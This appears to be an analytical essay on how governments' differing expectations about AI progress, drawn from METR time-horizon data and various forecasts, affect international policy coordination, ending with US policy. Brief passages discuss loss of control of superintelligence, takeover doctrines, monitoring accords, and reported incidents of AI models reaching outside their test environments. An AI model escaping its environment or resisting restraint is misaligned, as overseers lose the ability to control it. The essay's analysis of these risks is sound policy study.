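# Divergent national expectations about AI progress and their effect on international policy coordination

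## What governments disagree about when they disagree about AI progress

Every government that makes policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has a *national expectation*, which is what it assumes about how fast AI will progress and how much change it will bring. These assumptions show in its statements, planning documents and spending. Some governments prepare for systems that match or surpass people within a few years, while others prepare for a useful technology that spreads over decades.

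A state that expects machines to replace its scientists by 2030 may want to limit their development or to build them first. A state that expects only better office software will doubt that a treaty is worthwhile. Nagar and Eaves claim that such differences in belief block agreement, though conflicting interests could produce the same deadlock.

People usually summarize expectations about AI progress with a *timeline*, a belief about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, best given as the probability of reaching it by a certain date. The level they most often choose is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. An AGI date is a poor summary, though easy to quote and compare, because it combines or omits at least five beliefs: what counts as AGI, how fast capability grows, how fast the technology spreads, how large its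 effects are, and whether anyone can control it.

### Five beliefs behind one date

The word itself causes a good deal of the trouble. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the forecasting literature for RAND, a US research organisation, and found a whole family of definitions in use. Their own is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one asks for AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another borrows from human intelligence testing and yields a percentage: 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4, 57% for its successor GPT-5. *Transformative AI* sets capability aside and looks at consequences, asking for a change to economy and society comparable to the industrial revolution. Some forecasters translate that into a tenfold acceleration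 of economic growth. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report's prose, which the researchers then checked and revised. Its scope excludes national strategies, so it is a map of the possible beliefs and no guide to which government holds which.)

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked 1,580 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. One would expect the second event to follow soon after the first, and AI Impacts does not know quite why the answers are 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey. Two ministers could therefore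 disagree about AI timelines only because they had read answers to different questions.

Governments can also disagree about how fast capability will grow, including after the chosen date. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people tend to merge: that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The second claim requires a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so yields still better models. The loop could weaken at any link. For instance, extra labour may achieve little if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson moved strongly towards the first claim in November 2026 but only moderately towards the second.

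A new AI capability also takes time to affect a country. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. *Diffusion*, the spread of an existing technology through firms, public services and households, can be slow. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after US factories began to adopt it. But software can spread quickly over existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

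Governments can also disagree about how large AI's effects will be, including its effects on their power. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised on a response to the arrival of AGI. Given the same scenario, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first recommended a more aggressive response than others did, one that would have required cutting short the US government's normal procedures.

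The last disagreement is about control. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, holds that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its makers intend. Opinion in the field is much more varied. In the AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power, while nearly half gave a lower chance.

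Suppose two governments both think some company will have AGI, in the broad sense given above, by 2032. The first thinks this system will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within a year, that the country which owns it will dominate the rest, and that its makers may not be able to control it. The second thinks the system will be expensive to run, that hospitals and tax offices will take twenty years to reorganise around it, that it will add a little to growth each year, and that ordinary product testing will catch its faults. They could sign a joint statement that AGI is likely by 2032 and still disagree about whether to guard laboratories as closely as weapons plants. New evidence about the date would not resolve that disagreement.

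### How to tell what a government expects

A government can have a forecast of AI progress without publishing one. Outsiders can try to infer it from the government's public statements, the assumptions in its planning documents, and its spending and institutions, though each of these can mislead.

Declarations are the easiest evidence of a government's expectations to find, and perhaps the hardest to interpret. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for a voluntary worldwide slowdown of frontier AI development, President Trump disagreed, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes. His disagreement alone doesn't show what he expected of AI. A president who thought superintelligence was close and wanted his country to reach it first would reject a slowdown, but so would one who thought the danger was remote. Governments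 also use official statements to reassure voters, attract investors and warn rivals.

Planning documents commit a government to somewhat more, though this varies by section. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Headings like these would suit fast or slow AI progress equally well. Outsiders can learn more from a dated milestone or a condition for changing course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such conditions, which are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Writing either into a plan would show that a government took the event seriously, but not that it thought the event likely. Defence planners, for example, prepare for attacks they consider improbable because being unprepared would do so much harm.

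Spending and institutions are harder to fake than statements, but they are still ambiguous evidence of what a firm or government expects from AI. Sarma and colleagues treat large technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure, more than $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast of transformative capabilities, but they also list reasons to distrust it. A firm may spend because it fears a rival will develop these capabilities first, however likely it thinks they are. The firms that spend most also make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions are not independent evidence. Similarly, a ministry may subsidise data centres because it expects AGI or because it wants construction jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do some testing of AI capabilities, so each government evidently thinks frontier AI is worth watching,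 but it could think so while expecting AGI at almost any date.

The three kinds of evidence will often conflict, and not necessarily because a government is being hypocritical. A finance ministry can base its budget on modest productivity growth while the security services plan for machines that find software flaws better than any human. There is even a good argument for using different timelines for different policies. Dangerous capabilities can do harm before they are widely deployed, so safety policy should follow what laboratories can build, while labour and education policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. Such a government is probably better described as spreading *weight* (the probability it gives each scenario, openly or tacitly) over several scenarios than as believing in a single future. International assessments now also include ranges of scenarios.

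### Why informed people still differ

The best-known attempt to measure how fast AI capability grows comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays experts to do a task and times them, and runs the AI on the same task several times. It repeats this for more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

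Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours. METR (2026) then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months to about four.

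Changing the doubling time by a month or two in either direction greatly changes the forecast. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Starting from 16 hours, the slower trend reaches about a month of full-time work and the faster one about six months. Two governments could draw those two trends from the same chart and make very different plans.

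On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that METR's tasks could not support reliable measurements above sixteen hours. On the same page, METR warns against reading the numbers as a forecast for jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the human times are for people new to a project, who need longer than those who know it well.

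Outside checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

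METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Gains continued on tasks that a computer can check, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

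Data from real work inside AI companies can support either side, depending on how reliable the AI needs to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Earlier in the year, a sceptic could fairly have called results on such tasks flat, but that is no longer true. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a threshold of 80% success and finds that the systems manage tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark trend are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, and Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. The 80% figure is relevant to a government that wants to know whether AI can replace a department, while the 50% figure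 is relevant to one worried about an attacker who can tolerate failing half the time.

The most consequential recent evidence of AI progress is the hardest to inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it allowed several interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Foreign governments have no obvious way to determine which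 explanation is right.

Lifland and colleagues nonetheless revised their forecast substantially, mainly because of METR's report. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best human team without AI. The blogger thezvi, who broadly shares their alarm, still gives this less than a 50% chance of happening in 2027 in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

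The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, is at the other end, with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The institute made the date conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

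| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's own median) |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
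| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026, in Lee | AGI as defined above, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The dates 2028 and 2050 refer to different events, so the gap between them is not a 22-year disagreement. An AI company could stop needing human programmers in 2028, and the world could still wait until 2050 for a machine that beats top lawyers, economists and engineers at a tolerable price. Even the coding milestone is hard to relate to current measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

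Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is close to what the panel means by AGI, so the two groups do disagree by decades, although the panel answered half a year earlier and had not seen METR's report on Anthropic.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a modest reason to shade the panel's date earlier, because 18 months of capability gains cannot test a claim about 2050 and provide little evidence about diffusion. Discussion does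 not reliably produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, and that in one forecasting tournament superforecasters and AI specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured argument.

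## How an expected date changes a government's priorities

Unlike forecasters, who can leave a disagreement like this open, governments have to choose a policy before anyone knows which forecasters were right, because doing nothing about rapid AI progress is also a policy.

### The action threshold

Take a policy that costs *c* now. Rapid progress, if it comes, will cause a loss *L*, and the policy will prevent a share *e* of that loss. A government that gives rapid progress a probability *p* can expect the policy to save p × e × L on average. The policy is worth adopting when

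p × e × L > c, which is the same as p > c/(eL).

The quantity c/(eL) is the *action threshold*, the probability of rapid progress above which a given policy is worth its cost.

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering the same policy. It costs 1, the loss from rapid progress would be 20, and the policy would prevent half of that loss, so it is worth adopting if the probability of rapid progress is above 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.10. State A puts that probability at 0.40, expects a benefit of 0.40 × 0.5 × 20 = 4, and adopts the policy. State B puts it at 0.05, expects a benefit of 0.5, and declines.

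Both states reason correctly, and they agree on the policy's cost, how well it works and the size of the loss. Persuading State B would therefore take new evidence about AI progress or a cheaper policy, rather than another explanation of the policy. State A would pay up to 4 for this much protection and State B up to 0.5, so both would adopt the policy if it cost less than 0.5.

The size of a disagreement about AI progress is therefore a poor guide to whether it affects policy. Governments that assign probabilities of 0.15 and 0.90 would both adopt this policy, while governments at 0.09 and 0.11 would choose differently. A headline date is an even worse guide. A government whose central estimate for AGI is 2045 could still think there is a 15% chance of it by 2032, which would be enough to act on.

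Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this kind of calculation altogether in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that AI will change society gradually. An insurer can price the risk of a car accident from many similar past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither past cases nor a precise model, so their probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier book in which the two call estimates of AGI risk "not meaningful".

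I don't think a government can avoid this calculation by declining to estimate p. If it accepts the figures for c, e and L but rejects the policy because c is too high, it is acting as though p were below 0.10. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can be sure whether a policy meant to reduce the danger will reduce or increase it. If it increases the danger, e is negative and no value of p justifies the policy. They add that some restrictions on freedom are wrong when they rest on beliefs that reasonable people reject, and it's hard to say how much that should add to c.

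### Lead time

Most policies take effect some time after a government adopts them. The formula leaves out this delay, called the *lead time*. A treaty or a power grid that takes five years won't help with an event that comes in three. So the government should count only the probability that rapid progress comes after the policy has taken effect.

This can reverse State A's decision. Suppose State A thinks that 0.32 of its 0.40 probability falls within the next five years, and the policy is a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. The treaty can help only in the remaining 0.08. Its expected benefit is 0.08 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than its cost of 1, so State A declines it despite being much more worried about AI than State B. An equally effective order to AI companies that took a month to issue would still be worth almost 4 to State A.

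Very short timelines favour measures that a president or minister can take alone, such as export rules and emergency orders, and they can make diplomacy look pointless. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation needed a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of negotiation, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add that executive action is tempting because American lawmaking has accumulated so many veto points that ordinary policy is slow, while the president can act quickly through laws like the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry. A government with slow institutions may therefore prefer unilateral measures even if its timelines are fairly long.

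A government that expects dangerous AI soon still has some reason to pursue a treaty that would take years to negotiate. If its median date is three years away, it gives a 50% chance to later dates, some of them much later. A faster measure might also delay the danger until the treaty is ready. And if much of the harm would come from powerful systems spreading after someone first builds one, a late treaty could still prevent part of it.

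The time it takes to put a policy in place is also a reason not to wait for proof. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because it addressed future risks that nobody had yet observed. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if the evidence will arrive two years before the harm and the policy takes one year. If the policy takes five years, a government that waits will have it in place three years after the harm.

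A government that doubts progress will be rapid can prepare without adopting the full policy. Suppose State B could spend 0.2 now on staff, legal powers and technical expertise, so that it could introduce the policy quickly once rapid progress became obvious. It thinks this has a probability of 0.05. If it happened, the state would pay 1 for the policy and avoid a loss of 10, for a gain of 9. The preparation therefore has an expected value of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, more than twice its cost. This relies on the strong assumption that the signs will be clear and will come early enough. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar argument for governments in general. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what the systems will be able to do, and recommends keeping options open for a broad range of scenarios.

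### What near and distant dates favour

The same reasoning leads to different priorities in most areas of AI policy. The table compares a government that expects rapid progress within a few years with one that expects change over decades.

| Area | Rapid progress within a few years | Change over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Protect the largest data centres from theft and sabotage, and find out who is training what in them | Expand the power grid and give many firms and universities affordable access |
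| Model testing | Test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and while companies use them internally | Test products in the hospitals and offices that use them, and collect reports of failures |
| Labour policy | Prepare income support that could reach millions of people quickly | Strengthen the safety net and retrain people as their jobs change |
| Skills | Hire people who already understand frontier AI | Reform schools and universities, and teach AI literacy |
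| Adoption | Get AI to those who defend software and infrastructure first | Remove obstacles to its use across the economy |
| Export controls | Accept lost sales for a delay of months | Doubt that a delay of months is worth the lost sales |

A near date also makes it easier to identify whom a government has to deal with. If AGI arrives in three years, one of the few companies already at the frontier will probably build it, using chips from a supply chain that still has few suppliers. A government could try to approach all these companies and suppliers directly. Over fifteen years, more companies will enter, other governments may start programmes, and new chipmakers may appear. Private understandings with a handful of firms would then be much less useful, and laws, trained officials and relationships with foreign researchers would be more useful. A government that expects AGI soon should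 also be more willing to fund an imperfect institution now, since it has no time to look for a better one.

It is harder to say whether public warnings suit a government that expects AGI soon or one that expects it later. They can build support for slow measures like legislation, so they seem more useful to a government that expects to have time. But it is difficult to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and a foreign government that hears the warning may decide to build the technology first. This risk is greatest where officials have not yet thought much about AGI, since a warning about accidents tells them more than it would tell officials who already have.

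A government can do harm by planning for AI to replace workers earlier or later than it does. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan describes the choice individuals face. Someone who expects AI to replace all their work within a few years might reasonably try to get rich first, while someone who expects AI to amplify human work should build skills now. A person who chooses money and turns out to be wrong will have missed perhaps the best time in history to learn. A state would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it neglected its universities because it wrongly expected AI to replace their graduates. A state that expected the change too late might spend ten years training people for jobs that disappear in five.

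The value of export controls depends most on how much a delay of a few months matters. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call US controls on chip exports a "modest" intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They doubt that controls can keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long, because openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A few months hardly matter if AI spreads through an economy over decades, but they could decide who leads if AI is about to speed up its own development.

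### When governments agree on the date

Governments that expect the same date can still choose different policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines.

The dominance doctrine is the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain decisive power over everyone else. On this view, AI systems first take over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing and rivals can't catch up. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, cyberattacks and defences against nuclear missiles. Finally, it can disarm its opponents, or threaten to, with little harm to itself. People who believe this usually want their own side to stay ahead. Some hope that a coalition of democracies could win without a war and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for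 accepting limits on AI. Amadori and colleagues describe racing in this view as a competitive imperative with no guarantee of a good result, because its supporters aren't confident of winning.

People who hold the extinction doctrine largely share these expectations about speed and power, but they think researchers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence in time. They think a system far better than people at planning would defeat any attempt to restrain it, so it would matter little who had built it. They therefore favor stopping or slowing development, as many experts proposed in a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium that never took place.

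In the example, two governments could both put p at 0.40 and disagree about the sign of e. Suppose the policy is to halt the training of more powerful models at home. A government that fears losing control of AI expects the halt to prevent part of the loss. A government that fears a rival's victory expects the halt to bring that victory closer, so its e is negative. As p rises, the two governments become more certain of opposite policies. Better forecasts of AI progress would then worsen their disagreement unless the forecasts also settled whether anyone can control the resulting AI. Even a government that expects to win the race has some reason to hesitate, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power inside the winning state, as Amadori and colleagues note.

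Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without ending the economy or the system of separate states. They usually expect slower progress, but Amadori and colleagues also place in this group essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Supporters also disagree about labour policy. Optimists expect retraining to be enough, while pessimists expect most work to disappear and propose a universal basic income and a shift of taxes from labour to capital.

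These doctrines classify arguments more than people. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three: for the claim that democracies must have better models than China, for his estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe (including deliberate misuse), and for his vision of AI curing most diseases. A government contains many people, so its views are probably at least as mixed.

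### The case for gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important and compare it to electricity, but Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that its effects will unfold over "decades, not months or years". *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a better AI method changes little until someone turns it into a product, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the argument would hold even if researchers improved the methods arbitrarily fast.

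Safety is one of those limits. A tool for predicting sepsis, built by the medical software company Epic, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to make the cars safer before they could collect more real driving data. Habits are another limit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The second figure is now two years old, so it is better evidence of the gap between access and use than of current use.

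Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, the free press and fair labour markets, hire more technical experts, require transparency from developers, and build early-warning systems. They call all of these "no regret" policies, meaning that they are worth adopting however AI develops. Their list also includes more international cooperation, so expecting slow change does not give a government a reason to stay away from negotiations.

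Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to encourage competition, open models and a variety of regulators, and they concede that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. A compromise is difficult because the same measure has opposite effects in the two futures. Licences that restrict powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they concentrate power and create single points of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think such restrictions would fail, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and governments would need ever harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper.

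To get the benefits of AI, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend AI training for workers, open government data, a more reliable power grid and stronger safety nets. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan shortened the advice to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

Two omissions limit how far a government can rely on the essay. It excludes military AI, where many governments most fear falling behind, and it describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome without giving probabilities. State A could agree that gradual change is the most likely future, with a probability of 0.60, and still be right to act on the other 0.40.

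The journalist Derek Thompson praises the essay and largely accepts its economics, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He thinks AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers fail to anticipate, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. In a 2026 essay replying to him, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, and argue that safety from attack depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and allow that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they think that if restrictions can delay a capability's spread by only a few months, the urgent task is to strengthen defences before it arrives.

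*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is abnormal, since the West can't safely slow down its defences if adversaries are rapidly improving their means of attack. Two governments could therefore support the same defensive programme, one because it considers AI normal and the other because it considers AI abnormal, and they would discover how much they disagreed only when someone proposed sharing the programme.

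I find a later reply, Williams's (2026) *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, more persuasive. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their arguments show, at most, that others have exaggerated the speed and scale of change. None of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. The forecasting record gives sceptics some reason to doubt their view. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would score gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. One miss doesn't determine what State B's probability should be, but State B would only have to double its 0.05 to reach the threshold.

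In his 2026 talk, Narayanan stated more clearly what would make him change course. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still expects organisations to need decades to adapt. When Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its research AI carries out, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole research process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. METR's later report on Anthropic challenges his claim about research more than his claim about the wider economy.

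In the same reply, he makes an exception to the view that AI's risks come mainly from how people deploy it. He writes that a research process run entirely without people could break human control, though today's growing automation need not. He considers such closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. A rule against it would have to apply inside the laboratory, before there was any product to spread.

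## What the United States and China say and do about future AI

Almost all the companies at the frontier of AI are American or Chinese, so these two governments matter most to any attempt to slow or limit it. Commentators often describe them as racing each other to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give that phrase a narrow meaning: a state races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the wish to get there before anyone else. By AGI they mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

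1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing already, or soon will be.

A government can want very badly to lead in AI without believing the first two.

### What Washington means by winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headlined "Winning the Race", states in its introduction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. On this view, the winner is the country whose chips, models and applications everyone else uses. A country could win that contest gradually, even if its rivals had equally capable models. The introduction does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

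The same officials predict that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, a change at least as large as what forecasters call transformative AI. But they give no date, and they promise that AI will complement American workers, not replace them. Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, they say slow adoption by large organisations, especially in healthcare, is holding AI back. They propose rapid retraining for workers who lose their jobs and a new research hub in the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible impacts, but they don't say how likely each level of impact is.

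Other parts of the plan would suit faster AI progress. The White House asks intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and it wants high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and research into controlling AI systems. A government can justify these measures without much confidence in rapid progress. State B, which gives rapid progress a probability of only 0.05, had good reason to make inexpensive preparations like these.

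US officials have said little about when they expect AGI, and in their clearest statements they denied that it was close. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling ahead. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction and said events had disproved it. Both men wrote more than a year before METR's report on Anthropic, so they may have changed their minds. Sacks has since left the post but still advises the president, according to the Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

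Trump himself talks about how big AI is but says little about its timing. He told reporters that people were calling it bigger than the industrial revolution and far bigger than the internet, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. He was explaining his order of 29 September 2026, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that the order applies to exactly the systems that US law already called AI. The new name is therefore not evidence that he expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

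In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its goal is to speed up research with AI, not to acquire AGI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Department is to connect national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for this purpose. Trump's order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reprints, presents the mission as part of a race for "global technology dominance".

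Trump's refusal to slow AI down has been far more consistent than his advisers' forecasts. In his December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ties American leadership to security and "dominance across many domains" and accuses his predecessor of trying to paralyse the industry. In June 2026 he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he credits the country's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. But that order also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 60-day difference would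 matter to a government that expected superintelligence soon, but it would also matter to companies that release a new model every few months, whatever their long-term expectations.

On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which AI models reached outside their test environments, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all three. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so the signatories accept that a model can be dangerous before it is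 released.

The accord is voluntary, though the signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn it into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they appointed no common auditor and chose no common test method. The four layers also don't include a level of capability at which a company would have to stop. These terms could be acceptable to a government that thought superintelligence was near and controllable, or to one that mainly wanted to reassure the public.

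Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report is due in early February 2027. Clayton's explanation of his task comes closer to the logic of an AGI race than anything in the Action Plan. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to the Khaleej Times. He added that being second would increase the risks from adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, while being first would help the United States deal with them. By this reasoning, evidence that AI is dangerous is a reason to hurry. But Clayton did not say what the United States must be first to achieve, which could be AGI, cyberweapons or a dominant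 share of the world market.

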